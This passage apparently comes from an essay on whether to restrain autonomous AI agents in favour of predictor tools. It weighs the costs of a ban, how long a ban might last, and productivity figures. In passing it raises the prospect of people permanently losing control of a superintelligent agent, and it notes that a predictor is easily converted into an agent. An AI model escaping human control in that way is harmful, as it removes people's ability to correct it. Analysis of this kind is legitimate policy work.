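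People who think restraint gives up too much can point to all of these losses, which are certain, while the danger from agents is uncertain. Whether they are right depends partly on how bad the danger is. A delayed cure can still arrive, but people may never regain control of a superintelligent agent once they lose it. If somebody learns to build agents safely, people could still get the benefits later, though those who die in the meantime would not.

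Gwern accepts that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the spread of agents, but he thinks the pressure to use them will always remain. A ban would have to withstand that pressure every year. If there were a 3% chance each year that a government would repeal the ban or stop enforcing it, the ban would have about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years and a 5% chance of lasting a century.

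A trustworthy predictor would reduce the pressure to take people out of the loop by making their work more productive. If people keep 10% of the work under a ban on agents, they can work at 6.9 times the old speed, compared with 20 times without the ban. Without any AI, they would have stayed at the old speed. But the predictor also makes the ban easier to break, because turning it into an agent takes very little code.
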